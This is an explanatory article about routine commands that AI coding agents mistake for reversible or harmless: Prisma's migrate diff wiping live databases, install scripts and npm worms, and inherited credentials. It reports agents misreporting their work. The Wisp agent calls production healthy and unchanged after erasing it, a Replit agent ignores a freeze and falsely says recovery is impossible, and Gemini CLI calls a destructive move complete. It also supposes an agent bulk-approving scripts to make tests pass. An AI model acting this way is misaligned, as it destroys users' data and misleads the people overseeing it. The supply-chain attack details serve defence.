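# Routine developer commands that AI coding agents wrongly treat as reversible and harmless

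## What does it mean for a command to be reversible or harmless?

An AI coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that runs commands and edits files in a loop until it has finished a software task. Most of the commands it runs are ones that human programmers use all day without much thought, such as those that install a library, run tests, compare two versions of a database's layout or delete old files. Occasionally, one of these commands does far more than its name suggests, such as running a stranger's code, writing to a live service or destroying data that has no backup.

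Whether a command is reversible or harmless can depend on things the command itself doesn't show. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a small web shop, and the agent runs four commands. The first, `npm install`, appears to download the libraries the project needs (npm is a package manager, a program that fetches published JavaScript code by name). The second, `npm test`, appears to check the code and print which checks passed. The third is the `diff` command of the project's migration tool, the program that alters the database's tables as the code changes. It appears to print how the tables differ from what the code expects. The last, `rm -rf build`, appears to delete a folder of generated files that the next build will recreate. A reviewer glancing at these commands would probably approve all four, and would usually be right.

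### How an agent runs a command

The model only produces text. In the cycle that Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes, Claude replies with a block that names a command, and the developer's application runs it and sends back the output. Bolin (2026) describes the same cycle at OpenAI in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program around the model sends it the user's request and a list of tools. The model answers with either a final message or a request such as `cat README.md` (print this file), to run in a named folder. The program executes the request, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools. The model's only evidence of a command's effects is therefore the returned text and anything it goes on to look up, and that text may be just "12 passed" when a test run has also sent forty e-mails.

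The program that receives the command is a shell. GNU's *What is a shell?*, from the manual for the common shell Bash, describes a shell as both a command interpreter and a programming language. According to the manual, people can put a list of commands in a file and then use the file as a command, so one short line can run many others.

When a program finishes, it returns an exit code to the shell. Zero means success and any other number means failure; 127, according to GNU's *Exit Status*, means that Bash could not find the command. But some programs also use nonzero codes for ordinary results. `diff` exits with 1 when two files differ, and Anthropic lists the few commands for which Claude Code accepts a 1 as a valid result. Claude Code treats a 1 from any other command as a failure, even from `cmp`, which also exits with 1 when files differ. An exit code of zero also doesn't show whether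 anyone wanted the command run.

Agents can misread even the immediate result of a command. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes how a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It moved each file to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed the files one by one. It then listed the old folder, found it empty and reported that stage of the work complete.

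Programs also use settings that nobody types. Every running program has a set of `name=value` strings called environment variables, and any program it starts inherits a copy, as Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* explains. Web developers often keep their database's address and password in these variables. The Twelve-Factor App's *Config*, part of a set of rules for building web software, explains that this is because configuration varies between deployments and code does not. The same code can use a practice database on a laptop and the real one in production, the live system that users depend on. Developers commonly store these settings in a `.env` file, a plain text file of such pairs. Node.js' *Environment Variables* shows how a JavaScript program loads this file into its environment.

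The agent's `npm test` may thus pick up a database password that no one gave it. Keys and addresses that a command picks up this way are inherited credentials. Claude Code also applies the aliases and functions in the user's shell startup file, so a familiar command may run something the user defined years ago. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says the agent can run any command the user could.

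### Reversible from what state, by whom, and until when

Whether a command is reversible depends on the command, the state it acts on, the person or agent who must undo it, and the time available. Programmers tend to speak as if it depended on the command alone. For example, the sample instructions in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* give "editing files or running tests" as examples of local, reversible actions, and list deleting files and dropping database tables among those that need a person's confirmation. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it leaves out too much to be a definition.

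Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, have defined mathematically how reversibility depends on state. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) uses *a*[*s*] for the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*. For a chosen set of states *S*, the action is uniformly *S*-reversible if a single sequence of actions π undoes it from every state in *S* where *a* is possible. Formally, for every such *s*, π is possible in *a*[*s*] and π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*. Whether an action is reversible in this sense can therefore depend on which states *S* includes.

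Deleting the `build` folder is an example. Suppose *S* contains only states in which the folder holds the compiler's output and nothing else. The recipe is then to run the build again, which works if the build gives the same output every time. Now suppose *S* also contains a state with the same source code, but with a colleague's hand-written settings file in the folder. Deleting the folder produces the same state in both cases, so no fixed recipe can restore both. Saving a copy of the folder elsewhere beforehand solves this, because the copy preserves the difference and putting it back works in either case. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that work on shared resources, every tool has a preparatory step that saves whatever the undo will need before the tool writes anything, because a dropped database cannot be reconstructed afterwards.

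Real commands also have more than one possible outcome. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) says that a plan strongly reverts an action if, from every outcome, the plan can end only in the original state, and weakly reverts it if the original state is just one of the possible endings. Suppose an agent deletes the installed libraries and reinstalls them in a project that does not fix exact version numbers. The reinstall may restore the old versions or bring in newer ones, so it is only a weak reversal, and calling the deletion "reversible" overstates how reliably it can be undone. The paper counts an action as irreversible only if there is no relevant state from which it can be even weakly reverted. If nobody can rewrite the colleague's settings file, deleting `build` is reversible from one state but not from the other, so neither "reversible" nor "irreversible"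 fits it.

Whether a command is reversible also depends on who does the undoing. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, calls a side effect reversible only if that software can undo it from a recent snapshot (a saved copy) without outside help. By this definition, deleting a file from a remote store that the software does not control is irreversible, even if the store's administrator could restore the file in a minute. An agent can also mistake a reversible action for an irreversible one. Vanlightly describes how an agent from the company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database despite an instruction to touch nothing. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and got his data back.

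The ability to undo a change can also expire. *CoAgent* clears its saved material once an agent's changes become final, so they can no longer be undone. Even a snapshot that is kept can become outdated as other people build on the changed state. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this on small text files by applying an agent's edit, then another person's edit, and then trying to undo the agent's. Restoring the whole file from the snapshot erased the other person's work in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the edits touched separate paragraphs. Where they touched the same line, it left the file unchanged. The files were synthetic and no two people were writing at once, so the counts are weak evidence of how often this happens, but the same mechanism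 should apply more widely.

### Exact restoration, compensation and disclosure

Exact restoration means returning the affected state to what it was before the command. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for it. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The actor must already be able to write that state back without another person's intervention. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An edit to a private file with a saved copy meets all three conditions. An audit log may meet the first condition even when nobody can use it to restore the earlier state.

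Claude Code saves a checkpoint of a file's contents before Claude edits it, so the user can rewind the edit. Anthropic notes that checkpoints cover only file changes, not databases, remote services or deployments. If `npm test` writes rows to a remote database, rewinding the session does not remove them.

Compensation is a later action that makes up for an effect without fully restoring the earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who cancels a booked ticket but has to pay a fee. The idea comes from databases, where engineers split a long transaction into steps and pair each step with a compensating one, which they call a saga. Zhai and colleagues prove that if an agent has taken such an action and the user then wants something that conflicts with it, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating. The proof is short because their definition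 already includes that cost, but the result still matters in practice because using a better model would not recover the fee.

Once information reaches an outsider, no backup can undo the disclosure. If a command uploads a file containing a password to a public site, deleting the file removes that copy, but anyone who read it still knows the password. The owner can change the password, which compensates for the disclosure without undoing it. The undo function in *L3M* (2026), another system for running agents, has the same limit. It restores the agent's state but cannot retract what outsiders have already seen. The problem is much older than agents. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail store that let operators undo their mistakes but had to track and compensate for inconsistencies visible from outside.

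The classifications disagree about sent e-mail. Zhai and colleagues classify it as compensable because a correction can follow it, while *CoAgent* and *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* both treat it as unrecoverable. Each choice makes sense for some e-mails. A correction repairs nearly all the damage from a wrong meeting time, but very little of the damage from sending a customer list to the wrong address. It seems better to treat every sent message as a disclosure and to assess separately how much of the damage a follow-up could repair.

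### Why reversible and harmless are different properties

An action is reversible if the earlier state can be restored and harmless if it makes nobody worse off, and it can be either one without the other. Suppose an agent stops a warehouse's internal stock system to inspect its tables and restarts it twenty minutes later. The data is unchanged and nobody outside the company noticed, but the night shift stood idle for those twenty minutes. Waghmare and Sufi separate severity from reversibility for this kind of reason, since an action can do serious harm before anyone makes up for it.

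If a test run adds the line "test suite started, 14:02" to a log that accepts additions but not deletions, the change is permanent but harmless. Waghmare and Sufi found an effect almost as trivial in SQLite, a small database program. Creating a table and then dropping it normally returned the database to its earlier logical state, but if the table used automatic numbering, an empty internal table stayed behind. An agent that refused to run any command with an irreversible effect would have to refuse in both cases, and would get little work done.

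A command can do harm without changing anything. For example, printing the environment variables doesn't alter any files, but the application returns the output to the model, including any passwords it contains. Anthropic advises developers to redact secrets from the output before returning it.

### One command line on two machines

The same command can be harmless on one machine and destructive on another. Suppose a web shop's tests, run with `npm test`, start by emptying the tables of whichever database is listed in the `.env` file and filling them with invented orders. On one developer's laptop, the file lists a throwaway database, so nothing of value is lost. A colleague's file still lists the production database after last week's debugging, so running the tests there deletes the customers' orders. Both developers see the same list of passed checks and an exit code of zero. Whether the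 orders can be recovered depends on when someone last made a backup, whether the colleague has the authority to restore it, and how many orders have arrived since.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a milder version of this in web browsers. They typed text into a plain text box, closed the tab without saving and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Chromium 158 and Firefox 160 restored the text exactly, but Safari 18.5 restored an empty box. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor. The set-ups differed in more than the browser, so the result does not establish that Safari's engine caused the loss, but it does show that whether closing a tab is reversible depends on the set-up.

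The same trouble appeared when they tried to label each tool on a five-level scale from no effect to irreversible. One of the two reviewed the draft labels with an AI's suggestions at hand and agreed with 75 of 148. Some of the disagreements were about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change. *L3M* lists its general shell tool as having no undo, even inside a sandbox (an environment that limits what a command can reach) with no network access, and by default it sends every call for review.

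## How can a command meant only to compare or inspect erase a database?

A command like the migration tool's `diff`, the third in the web shop example, can erase a database, though it probably looks like the safest of the four because it prints only a list of differences. In 2026, such a command from a popular tool called Prisma erased two live databases while agents were running it, and a third for a user who doesn't mention an agent. Each time, Prisma received the address of the production database where it should have received the address of a database it could safely wipe.

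### Why the comparison needs a database it can wipe

Prisma is a toolkit for working with databases in JavaScript or TypeScript. The developer describes the tables in a schema file, and Prisma generates migrations from the changes to that file. A migration is a file of SQL commands that change the structure of the tables, for example by adding a `coupon` column to `orders`. The migration history is the folder that holds all the migrations in order.

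The shop's table layout therefore exists in three versions: the schema file, the migration history and the live database. These should match, but after a failed migration they often don't. *Improving Prisma Migrate DX with two new commands* (Norman, 2022) introduced `prisma migrate diff` to find the discrepancies. The command compares any two of the three versions, or one of them with an empty database, and prints either a summary of the differences or an SQL script that would turn the first layout into the second.

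The schema file and the live database each show the tables directly, but the migration history only lists changes. If the first migration creates `orders`, the ninth adds `coupon` and the thirtieth renames it `discount_code`, no single migration shows the finished table. Developers can also edit the SQL that Prisma generates, so a program that only read the files would have to understand whatever they wrote. Prisma instead runs the whole history in a shadow database, which Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes as a second, temporary database, and inspects the resulting tables. `migrate diff` needs a shadow database whenever either side of the comparison is a migrations folder.

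Suppose the developer wants to know whether production matches the shop's thirty migrations. Going by Prisma's documentation and the description of its engine in Mintlify's *schema engine*, the command does roughly this:

1. It connects to the shadow database.
2. It erases everything in the shadow database's schema, including all the tables.
3. It runs the thirty migrations there in order, which creates the tables again, normally without any rows.
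4. It reads the resulting layout.
5. It compares that layout with production's and prints the differences.

Step 2 erases the database because an `orders` table left over from the previous run would make the first migration fail when it tried to create another, and a leftover column could show up as a false difference. Madden (2026) writes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, that the wipe happens at the start of every run without a prompt. A prompt would seem pointless because the database should hold only what the previous run left behind.

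Prisma can often create and delete the shadow database itself, at least for `migrate dev`, the command developers use to write new migrations. But many hosting companies don't let customers create databases with SQL commands. The developer then has to set up a shadow database by hand and give Prisma its address. If that address is the production database's, step 2 erases the customers' orders and step 3 puts empty tables in their place. Prisma warns developers not to use the same address for the main and shadow databases, because this "might delete all the data in your database".

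Norman's post calls `migrate diff` "a read-only command" that writes nothing to the database it examines. This is accurate as long as that database isn't also the shadow database. The post doesn't mention the shadow database, so a reader could easily take "read-only" to cover everything the command touches.

Answer Overflow's support thread *Production Migrations after Dev Migrations* shows the command used as Prisma intended, with one variable for the main database's address and another for the shadow database's. Atlas, a rival tool, also uses a scratch database for its `migrate diff` command. In the examples in Atlas' *Automatic Schema Migration Planning*, the scratch address begins with `docker://`, which refers to a throwaway database in a container. An address like that is much harder to confuse with production than Prisma's shadow address, which has the same form as any other database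 address.

### The Wisp case

Wisp, which sells blogging software, learned that its database had been wiped when a returning user logged in and got a new account. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published on 10 July 2026, reconstructs what happened from the database and the saved log of a Claude Code session.

The agent was working in a Git worktree, an extra working folder attached to the same code repository. A `.env` file left there after an earlier debugging session contained the production address with the owner's full rights. The agent wrote, "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Seconds later it ran `npx prisma migrate diff` with three options, two of which contained the variable `$PROD`, which held the production address.

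The command compared the migration history (`--from-migrations`) with the production database (`--to-url "$PROD"`). The `--shadow-database-url "$PROD"` option also made production the shadow database, which the command wipes. Afterwards the agent reported, "Prod is completely healthy. No changes made: all read-only."

The command's output may well have supported that report. `migrate diff` compares structure and ignores rows, so its output wouldn't show that the customer records were gone. And if Prisma rebuilt production from the migrations before reading its structure, the two would have matched. Wisp doesn't reproduce the output, so this is a guess, but it would explain why the agent reported that a database it had just emptied was healthy.

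The agent seems to have misunderstood what the command's last option does. *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database*, a companion post by Wisp, explains the mistake by noting that the word "diff" implies comparison and not change. The post also argues that the agent had no way to know that the difference between staging (a rehearsal copy of the system) and production mattered. That seems less convincing, because the command contains `$PROD` twice and the agent's report refers to "Prod".

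Wisp's evidence for what happened is unusually detailed. The obvious suspect was a mass deletion of rows, but the application's logs showed none. Wisp then queried the catalogue, the internal tables in which PostgreSQL (the database program Wisp used) keeps records about all the other tables. It found the following:

- The `User` table had three rows, all created after the suspected time of the wipe.
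- The table in which Prisma notes which migrations it has applied, `_prisma_migrations`, no longer existed.
- Every important table had an estimated row count of -1, the value PostgreSQL gives a new table before it has gathered statistics.
- The counters of deleted rows were close to zero.
- A separate group of tables, which belonged to another tool and not to Prisma, still had months of data.

Together these findings show that something dropped the tables and created new ones. The missing migrations table is the strongest evidence, because SQL's `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table in one go, would also leave the deletion counters low but would leave the table in place. The surviving group of tables suggests that Prisma did this, since a command that dropped the whole database would have removed them too.

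But Wisp couldn't tell from the catalogue which Prisma command was responsible. `prisma db push`, which makes a database match the schema file without running the migrations, might have left much the same traces if used with its option to force a reset. Wisp ruled out its automated deployment system, which ran only two Prisma commands, both safe. Claude Code saves every session to disk, so Wisp searched the nearly 2,000 session files on the machine for the names of destructive Prisma commands and options, and one file matched.

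The search pattern that Wisp printed omits `migrate diff`, the command that wiped the database, even though the investigators were looking specifically for dangerous Prisma commands. The pattern includes `db push`, `migrate reset`, `migrate dev` and a couple of override options, so the file must have turned up because it also contained one of those.

The session log records the command at 14:32:39 UTC. The first new user appeared in the emptied database at 14:33:51, 72 seconds later. Wisp says this match turned its reconstruction from "highly likely" to "certain". The timing alone doesn't justify certainty, because the new user's row only shows that the wipe happened before 14:33:51. But the log also contains a command whose documented effect is exactly the damage Wisp found, so another explanation is unlikely. The account is Wisp's own and advertises its product, but the technical details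 closely fit Prisma's documentation.

### The same mistake on Supabase and Railway

Less than three weeks after Wisp's post, another developer lost a database in the same way. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the case to 28 July. An agent running Claude Opus 5 was repairing the schema of a personal project on Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

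In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, the Russian security journalist Antipov (2026) gives more detail from the developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The wipe removed nearly 130 records about software tools, 21 comparison configurations, and the site's users, reviews and likes. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, themselves disappeared because the project's migrations folder was out of date and had never included them. This supports the explanation that Prisma wiped the database and rebuilt it from the migrations, which would leave out any table missing from the migrations and bring the others back empty.

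Unlike Wisp's agent, this one noticed its mistake. After a few minutes, it wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The admission may have saved some time, but the developer still had to use backups and other sources to recover or rebuild the content, and got most of it back.

The user azarapersi described the same error at around the same time in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on the support forum of Railway, another hosting company. The user wrote "I ran" and didn't mention an agent. An agent could have been involved, but a tired human could make this mistake just as easily.

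The Railway command is in one way even more surprising than Wisp's, because it compared only local text files, those in the migrations folder and the schema file. The only database it needed was the shadow, and the user gave it the production database, which belonged to a live business and had 66 applied migrations. Afterwards the database had no tables, although Prisma should normally have rebuilt them from the migrations. Perhaps one of the migrations failed during the replay, but the post doesn't include the output.

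The user had no automatic backups and asked whether Railway could recover anything from its disks. An automated reply said Railway could not restore data lost through a user's own actions and recommended turning on backups. The forum later marked the thread as solved for inactivity.

Three cases, all reported by the people who lost the data, can't show how often this happens. Nobody seems to have counted how many times agents run `migrate diff` with a correct shadow address, and such runs would not be reported. The cases do show that a single wrong value is enough to erase a database, and that Prisma did so without a confirmation prompt.

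### Which versions accept the flag

`migrate diff` first appeared in Prisma 3.9.0 in February 2022. Prisma's *Upgrade to v7* lists `--shadow-database-url` among the options removed from the command in version 7, which was released on 19 November 2025 (Prisma, 2025). The Wisp and Railway commands, and the Supabase one as Antipov describes it, all used this option, so all three projects were presumably still on version 6 or older about eight months after version 7 came out. Old instructions also stay in use. One of Prisma's own error messages still mentioned the removed option when happinessee (2026) submitted *fix(schema-engine): remove reference to removed --shadow-database-url flag from error message*, which a maintainer approved in April 2026.

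Prisma 7 still uses a shadow database, but the developer now sets its address in `prisma.config.ts`, next to the main database's address. Prisma still warns against using the same address for both. An agent can no longer supply the shadow database's address on the command line, so a mistake in the middle of a session is less likely. However, a wrong address in the file will apply to every later run.

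Version 7 also makes the mistake harder for a reviewer to see. In Wisp's command, `$PROD` appears twice. A version 7 command for the same comparison contains no addresses, only options that refer to the configuration file. In Prisma's examples, that file takes both addresses from environment variables. A reviewer would have to open the file and then find the variables' values to learn which database Prisma was about to wipe.

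Version 7 also stopped loading `.env` files automatically, which Prisma says removes "any accidental loading" of environment variables. But the first line of Prisma's own sample configuration loads the `.env` file, and Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, loads such files automatically, so a stray file like Wisp's could still supply the address. Prisma 8, which Madden's post introduces, removes the shadow database.

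Prisma had already put a safeguard on a more obviously dangerous command, `prisma migrate reset`, which deletes all the data in a database and runs the migrations again. According to Prisma's command reference, the tool can detect when Claude Code, Cursor or several other agents have started it. If one of them tries `migrate reset --force`, Prisma blocks the command and instructs the agent to get the user's explicit consent. The entry for `migrate diff` mentions no such check, although that command can do much the same damage to a database and its name doesn't suggest any danger. Prisma's newer reference page, *diff*, also doesn't warn that the command may wipe a shadow database.

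### Other inspection commands that can act

Prisma's command is an extreme case, but several everyday commands also do more than their names suggest. PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command shows how the database would carry out a query, without running it. Developers use it to find out why a query is slow. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` adds the time each step took, which PostgreSQL can measure only by running the statement. Most `SELECT` queries change no data, so running them is harmless, but `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM orders` deletes every row in the `orders` table and reports how long the deletion took.

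The standard precaution is to open a transaction (a group of changes that the database can still cancel), run the statement and roll the transaction back. This restores the rows, but a few side effects can remain. For instance, an `INSERT` tested this way still uses up order numbers, because PostgreSQL doesn't roll back the counters that generate them.

Even a `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading data, can change things if it calls a function. `SELECT setval('orders_id_seq', 1)` sets the counter for new orders back to 1, so the next orders may clash with existing ones. `SELECT pg_terminate_backend(...)` closes another user's connection. Developers can also write their own functions, and one with a name like `check_orders()` may contain a `DELETE`. Giving the agent an account that can only read tables prevents most of this, but PostgreSQL lets a function run with its owner's rights instead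 of the caller's.

The Unix command `find` is the most familiar example. `find . -name '*.log'` lists every log file in the current folder and the folders inside it. Adding `-delete` at the end deletes those files, and adding `-exec` runs another program on each one. Putting the same options in a different order can also change what is deleted, because `find` works through them from left to right. If `-delete` comes before `-name`, `find` tries to delete everything in the folder, whatever its name.

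Terraform, a tool for managing servers and other cloud resources, has a `plan` command that previews changes. The preview often requires current information, which a project can look up through a data source called `external` that runs a program the project specifies. That program is supposed to have no side effects, but Terraform can't enforce this. If a colleague wrote a lookup script that also registers a new server, each run of `terraform plan` could register another one.

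An agent can also turn an inspection into a change by passing its output to another command. An example on Prisma's reference page for `migrate diff` pipes the generated SQL script to `prisma db execute`, which runs it on the configured database. This is a legitimate way to repair a database after a failed migration, but someone who reads only the first few words of the line would think it only makes a comparison.

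The names `migrate diff`, `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` and `terraform plan` describe the reports these commands produce, but not what they may have to run to produce them. `find` and `SELECT` are a little different because they can combine a search and an action in one command. The safety of any of these commands may depend on an option, the body of a function or an address in another file. A reviewer therefore has to check what the command will run, and on which system. For Wisp's command, asking why `$PROD` was there twice would have been enough.

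## What else runs when an agent installs a package?

For most of npm's history, `npm install`, the first command in the web shop example, copied files and also ran install scripts, which are programs included in some packages. These scripts often have a good purpose, such as compiling a component written in C++, but they also let any stranger whose package ended up in a project run code on the developer's computer. npm 12, released in July 2026, blocks install scripts by default, but strangers' code can still run in several other ways.

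### From a package name to a running program

Suppose the agent wants to tidy up the shop's code and runs `npm install eslint`. ESLint is a popular program that checks JavaScript for mistakes. Before npm 12, roughly the following happened:

1. npm looked up the name in its package registry, the public store of JavaScript packages, and picked a version, usually the newest. If the agent had misspelled the name or made it up, npm would have fetched whatever package had that name.
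2. npm read the list of packages that ESLint depends on, then the lists for those packages, and so on down the dependency tree. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, follows one branch from ESLint through `file-entry-cache` and `flat-cache` to `keyv`, a package that few ESLint users ever chose to install.
3. npm fetched the packages. Most came from the registry, but a dependency could also point to a Git repository or a web address. A stranger's code could already run at this point. As GitHub (2026), which owns npm, explains, a Git dependency could include a settings file that replaced the Git program with another one, even if the user had turned install scripts off.
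4. npm unpacked the packages into a folder called `node_modules`, which by itself ran nothing.
5. npm ran any scripts the packages had listed as `preinstall`, `install` or `postinstall`. Packages from Git or a local folder could also have a `prepare` script.
6. If a package contained a file called `binding.gyp` but no install script, npm tried to compile the package's native code. Durnas (2026), in *npm v12 delivers one of the biggest security improvements in years*, points out that a package with no listed scripts could therefore still run code during installation.

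If the project has a lockfile, which records the exact package versions from an earlier installation, npm normally installs those versions. Adding or updating packages is therefore riskier.

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) reports that only 2.2% of npm packages declare install scripts, but that an average package implicitly trusts 79 others. The two figures come from separate studies, but together they suggest that a tree of 80 packages has one or two install scripts. Each script runs with the user's full privileges, so it can read the `.env` file and send its contents anywhere. The agent would probably see only a line such as "added 80 packages", because npm has long hidden the output of dependency scripts that succeed.

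### Python, Rust and other languages

Python packages come in two forms. A source distribution is an archive that pip, Python's usual package manager, has to build, and building it can run ordinary Python code in a file called `setup.py`. A wheel is already built, so pip normally just unpacks it. `pip install` may do either, depending on what the package's author uploaded. Even `pip download`, which sounds like a safe way to inspect a package before installing it, may run a source distribution's build code to find out what the package depends on.

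An attacker can choose to upload only a source distribution, so Robert's (2026) view that the problem is "neutralised in practice by wheels" seems too optimistic. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) examined 370 Python packages and recorded 266 cases of malicious code that ran during installation or building, but only 25 of code that ran on import, when a program first loads the package. A developer can tell pip to accept only wheels, but even a wheel can install a file that Python runs every time it starts.

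A Rust package can include a build script, `build.rs`, that runs when Cargo, Rust's package manager, compiles the project. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (2023) notes that this script can contain any code and can come from indirect dependencies. An agent can trigger it with `cargo build`, `cargo test` or even `cargo check`, which looks for errors without producing a finished program.

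| Package manager | When a dependency's code can first run |
|---|---|
| npm before version 12 | During installation |
| npm 12; pnpm 10 and later | During installation if someone has approved it, otherwise when a program loads it |
| pip, source distribution | While pip builds the package |
| pip, wheel | Normally when a program imports it |
| Cargo (Rust) | When Cargo compiles the project |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | During installation, if the package has a native extension |
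| Go; Composer (PHP) | Normally when a program that uses it runs |

Agents sometimes notice a problem only after installing a package. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes test projects that called for installing altered copies of well-known npm and Rust packages from an untrusted registry. Anthropic's Opus model refused when the registry was at an outside web address. When the registry was on the same machine, Opus installed the package and warned about it only after the code had run. Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 installed the packages in both cases without a warning.

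### From Nx to ChainDrop

On 26 August 2025, attackers published infected versions of Nx, a build tool with about six million installs a week. *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account (Strumpflohner, 2025), says that the attackers had stolen the team's npm publishing token and that the packages stayed up for four hours. A `postinstall` script searched the machine for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini if they were installed, and uploaded what it found to a public GitHub repository.

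Some people may have run the script without installing Nx on purpose. Semgrep's *Security Alert* (2025) tells users of an Nx editor extension to search their logs for `npx -y nx@latest --version`. This command prints the version number of the latest Nx, but `npx` does so by running the package, which it first installs if necessary. During those four hours, that installation could run the attackers' script.

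Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), appeared the next month. It stole credentials from each machine, then used the victim's npm account to publish infected versions of the victim's packages. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported over 500 compromised packages.

A second version appeared on 24 November 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 affected packages, with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads. This version used a `preinstall` script, which the security research team Unit 42 (2025) says greatly widened its impact. If the worm could neither steal useful credentials nor spread, it tried to delete the user's home folder.

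The number of victims is uncertain. Datadog Security Labs found stolen data in the accounts of over 500 GitHub users, while Unit 42 reported about 350 users but far more repositories. The worm sometimes uploaded one victim's data through another victim's account, so neither figure is the number of people infected.

More attacks followed in 2026. On 31 March, attackers used a hijacked account to publish two infected versions of axios, a library that programs use to make web requests. Durnas puts its downloads at about 100 million a week. A related worm spread through more than a hundred packages in May, and Robert reports that 57 packages from the Mastra project were infected on 17 June.

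The worm that researchers call ChainDrop appeared on 4 August, 27 days after npm 12. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions infected in under four hours. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory from two days later, gives a lower count, over 1,300 versions. One of the infected packages was `keyv`, which has more than 150 million weekly downloads. That figure doesn't measure infections, because a project would get the infected version only if its version settings allowed it.

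Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) notes that the install script worked only where the package manager permitted dependency scripts. Machines infected this way must therefore have used an older version of npm or another tool that allowed the scripts, or someone must have approved them.

### Why uninstalling a package does not undo the install

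Deleting `node_modules` removes the package's files, but it doesn't undo what an install script changed elsewhere, and the script can change anything the user can. Strumpflohner advises people who installed the infected Nx to check their shell startup files for a command that shuts the computer down. Shai-Hulud 2.0 installed a program in the user's home folder that let the attackers run commands remotely. On developers' own machines, ChainDrop started a separate process that could keep collecting credentials after the installation finished.

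Deleting the folder can't undo data theft either. Attackers can use what they stole long after the package is gone. In the Nx attack, they began logging in with stolen GitHub tokens on 28 August, two days after the infected versions appeared, and made some of the victims' private repositories public, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* (2025).

The usual remedy is to revoke the stolen credentials and issue new ones. CISA advised doing this immediately in response to the first Shai-Hulud worm. With ChainDrop, doing it first could have made things worse. Marinho explains that the worm left a small program on the machine that tested the stolen GitHub token every minute. If the token stopped working, the program ran a command supplied by the attackers. They could change the command, so its effect was unpredictable, but it might have deleted the user's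 files.

Marinho therefore recommends disconnecting the machine from the network without turning it off, saving the evidence, removing the malware and only then revoking the credentials. Disconnecting is safe because the program reacts to a rejection from GitHub, which it can't receive offline. Marinho also recommends rebuilding any machine where the malware definitely ran, since a list of known malicious files may be incomplete.

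An agent that discovered the infection might well delete `node_modules`, revoke the token and report that it had cleaned up. It would be better for the agent to stop and tell someone, because it can't know what the install script changed. Installing the package in a sandbox with no credentials would have left much less to steal.

### What pnpm and npm now block

pnpm, a rival to npm that installs from the same registry, stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default in version 10, released on 7 January 2025. npm did the same in version 12 on 8 July 2026, eighteen months later. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) lists three things that npm 12 no longer does without permission:

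- It doesn't run dependencies' install scripts, including the automatic native builds.
- It doesn't fetch dependencies from Git repositories.
- It doesn't fetch dependencies from other web addresses, such as an archive on someone's website.

npm 12 skips unapproved scripts, continues the installation and lists the affected packages at the end. The developer can then approve any that need their scripts. npm records the decisions in `package.json`, the project's main settings file, so colleagues can share them.

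By default, an approval covers only the installed version. If attackers later take over an approved package and publish a new version, npm will block that version's install script until someone approves it. This should stop most attacks like those on Nx and axios, in which the dangerous code was in an install script. A typical dependency tree has only one or two of these scripts, so reading them before approving them also seems feasible.

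### What can still run

The approval step may be the weakest part of this arrangement. Suppose the shop's tests fail because npm skipped the setup script for `canvas`, a drawing library. npm lists `canvas` and four other packages as awaiting review. The agent could approve `canvas` alone, but `npm install-scripts approve --all` approves all five and clears the warning. npm's documentation describes this as a step to take after reviewing the scripts, but the command doesn't check whether anyone has.

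There doesn't seem to be a published case of an agent doing this. The mistake is easy to imagine, though, because an agent told to make the tests pass has a reason to run the command and may have no reason to read the scripts. A developer can partly guard against it by explicitly denying a package, since `approve --all` doesn't override a denial. The agent can also list the pending scripts with `npm install-scripts ls`, which is read-only.

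npm 12 also still runs the project's own install scripts. This is reasonable when the developer wrote the project. But agents often download someone else's repository and run `npm install` inside it, and then the project's "own" scripts are a stranger's.

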